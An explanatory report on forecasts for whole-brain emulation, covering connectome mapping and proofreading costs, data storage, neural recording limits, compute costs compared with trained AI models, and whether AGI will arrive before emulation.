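Zanichelli and colleagues call brain models "severely data-constrained" and consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. They estimate that the cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen from $16,500 per neuron in today's money, for the worm in the 1980s, to roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

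A human brain would cost more than that at current prices, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches. Schons reports that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct the software's tracing of a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, correcting 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million years of full-time work. In the largest piece of human cortex mapped so far, researchers have fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

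In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated what a complete mouse connectome would take. Schons gives its main figures:

- $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years
- $7–21 billion for human proofreading
- about 500 petabytes of images
- up to 17 years in total.

Software has since reduced the amount of proofreading needed. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which learned the shapes of neurons from thousands of tracings that people had checked. When two fragments might belong to the same cell, it scores how much the joined shape looks like a neuron. Schons says this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to between $90 million and $260 million, about the cost of the imaging.

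Expansion microscopy could also make the imaging cheaper, because it needs only light microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio is developing protein "barcodes" for this method. Each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies reveal, so software can match two pieces of a cell even when it cannot follow the fibre between them.

With these advances, Schons thinks a mouse connectome might take about five years and $100 million, although elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He multiplies the $100 million by 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Mapping a brain for $1 billion would mean spending, in total, about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. Nobody has yet tested the new methods on a complete mammalian brain. A US National Institutes of Health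 programme started in 2023 aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Storage is another large expense. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 2 zettabytes would cost $480 billion a year. Recent AI methods compress such images up to 128-fold, which could reduce the cost to about $4 billion a year.

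Even a complete wiring map would not show the neurons' activity. The largest recordings follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would give 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that rate, it would reach the mouse figure around 2050 and the human figure in the 2070s, unless physical limits stopped it first. Emulating a mammal's brain sooner would therefore require inferring much of each neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules.

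Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, his optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which would put a human emulation as late as the late 2090s.

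### Whether other AI will arrive first

Emulation can be a route to AGI only if developers don't reach AGI first by training AI models. An essay posted online in 2026, based mostly on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, argues that they almost certainly will. Its author, an analyst, expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Schons's earliest date for a human emulation falls after that 20-year period.

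Sandberg's results give emulation at most a 2.4 per cent chance of arriving first if AGI arrives by 2040, or 10 per cent with the older price data. If AGI takes until 2064, the chance is about even. The argument that emulation will come too late therefore depends on AGI arriving in the next few decades. Forecasters disagree about whether it will, and their record on hardware prices is little help in judging who is right.

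The analyst also compared the cost of running an emulation with that of running a trained model. The estimate for an emulation starts with the detailed neurons in the 2025 report and adds lasting changes in synapses. Storing the synapses would take about 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's AI processors (range 10,000 to 40,000). At $2 an hour per processor, the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

| Worker | H100 processors needed | Cost |
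|---|---|---|
| Human professional | None | About $200 an hour |
| Emulated human | About 20,000 | $40,000 an hour, for one to five hours of thinking |
| One copy of a leading AI model | 8 to 16 | 3 to 9 cents for a 2,000-word memo |

The same processors could thus run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of an AI model. Leading models also have far fewer parameters, or adjustable numbers, than a model of a human brain would. Schons estimates that they had about 10^12 in late 2025. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, a mouse brain would need roughly that many and a human brain about a thousand times as many.

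The estimate for the emulation is probably too low. It assumes that a program can work at lower precision, calculate at a synapse only when a spike arrives, and discard many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has checked whether a detailed brain model would still work without those synapses. Fudan's simulation ran far slower than a real brain on 14,012 older processors, even though it had less than a third as many synapses as the analyst assumed. A higher cost would make emulation even less competitive.

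But the price of a memo is a fair comparison only for work that a trained model does as well as a person. If training never produced a system with the full range of human abilities, an expensive emulation might still be worth running. The analyst considers such a failure unlikely because AI has improved quickly in recent years and evolution did not design the brain for efficient computing. These are reasons to expect further progress, but they don't guarantee AGI.

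Emulation research could also lead to AGI indirectly, if scanning revealed a principle that AI developers could use. The essay lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the method behind current AI, and counts two as strongly influenced by neuroscience: the idea of a neural network and convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image. Using this count and research budgets, it estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. This is an average, since most research would contribute nothing but one important discovery might save years.

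A commenter on the essay agreed that emulation was a bad investment for reducing the risks of AGI and did not dispute the timelines or costs, but advised the analyst to explain how AI had helped to write the essay. The analyst replied that the ideas and most of the main text were human work. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the cost calculations, so they deserve more checking than published estimates.

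### Whether AI will speed up emulation

AI has already made emulation easier by reducing the amount of proofreading that connectomes need. More capable AI might also choose experiments, fit models to recordings and find ways to simulate neurons with less computation. If so, a forecast that assumes laboratories will keep working at today's pace could predict emulation decades too late.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process of mapping a brain much. The process has dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling tissue, and better software does not speed up chemical reactions. Laboratory skills also take years to learn. If a project needs six years of analysis and four years of laboratory work, removing all the analysis still leaves four years.

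The analyst tried to estimate the shortest possible time by assuming that superintelligent AI exists and money is plentiful. Scanning a human brain in one year by expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 fast microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers or equivalent robots. They would have to divide the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each of which would spend four or five days in chemical baths and under the microscope. The estimate of 16,000 microscopes assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing microscope with the resolution of another. With the microscopes currently used for this resolution, scanning the brain in a year would take 900,000 machines.

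Learning how synapses change over hours and days could take as long as the scan. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure the result. The neurons take one to three months to mature, regardless of the researchers' skill. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. Researchers would also want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before risking a human brain.

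The analyst concludes that a human emulation would take about six months after AGI if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Schons's dates are much later, but he did not assume help from superintelligent AI. AI could bring emulation decades closer and still make it irrelevant as a route to AGI, because AGI would already exist. People might still build emulations for other reasons, such as medical research or preserving a particular person.

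Emulation might still matter if governments halted AI development but allowed work on emulation to continue. The analyst considered this the best case for funding emulation now, but put the chance that such a halt holds and emulations are useful at about 1 per cent. Even then, $100 million spent before AGI would bring the first emulation forward by only about a week, since better AI would soon redo most of the early work. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation could help make advanced AI safe, but has become less sure because AI has developed so quickly.

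### Forecasts when the level of detail is unknown

Moving from level 4 to level 6 delays a $1 million emulation by 25 years on the roadmap's supercomputer trend, from 2019 to 2044, and by 45 years on the ordinary-computer trend. Better data on computer prices could show which trend to use, but not which level a brain model needs. A single date such as 2064 is an average over the levels, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

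Uncertainty about the level of detail an emulation needs also makes failed forecasts hard to interpret. If a team builds a spiking model of a mouse brain and the mouse it controls cannot learn, the model may lack necessary chemistry, or it may have the right level of detail but incorrect synapse settings. Missing chemistry should shift the hardware forecast by decades, while incorrect synapse settings should leave it unchanged, because the team would need better measurements.

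Forecasts about small animals can help separate these cases, because researchers can measure the wiring, the molecules and most of the activity in the same fish or fly. Schons's forecast of an accurate fly or fish emulation can be checked by 2034. If point neurons are enough, the case for the roadmap's earlier dates becomes stronger, though mammals could still need more detail. If models of these animals keep failing even with complete data, the dates for level 6 or beyond become more relevant, and those are decades later on both trends.
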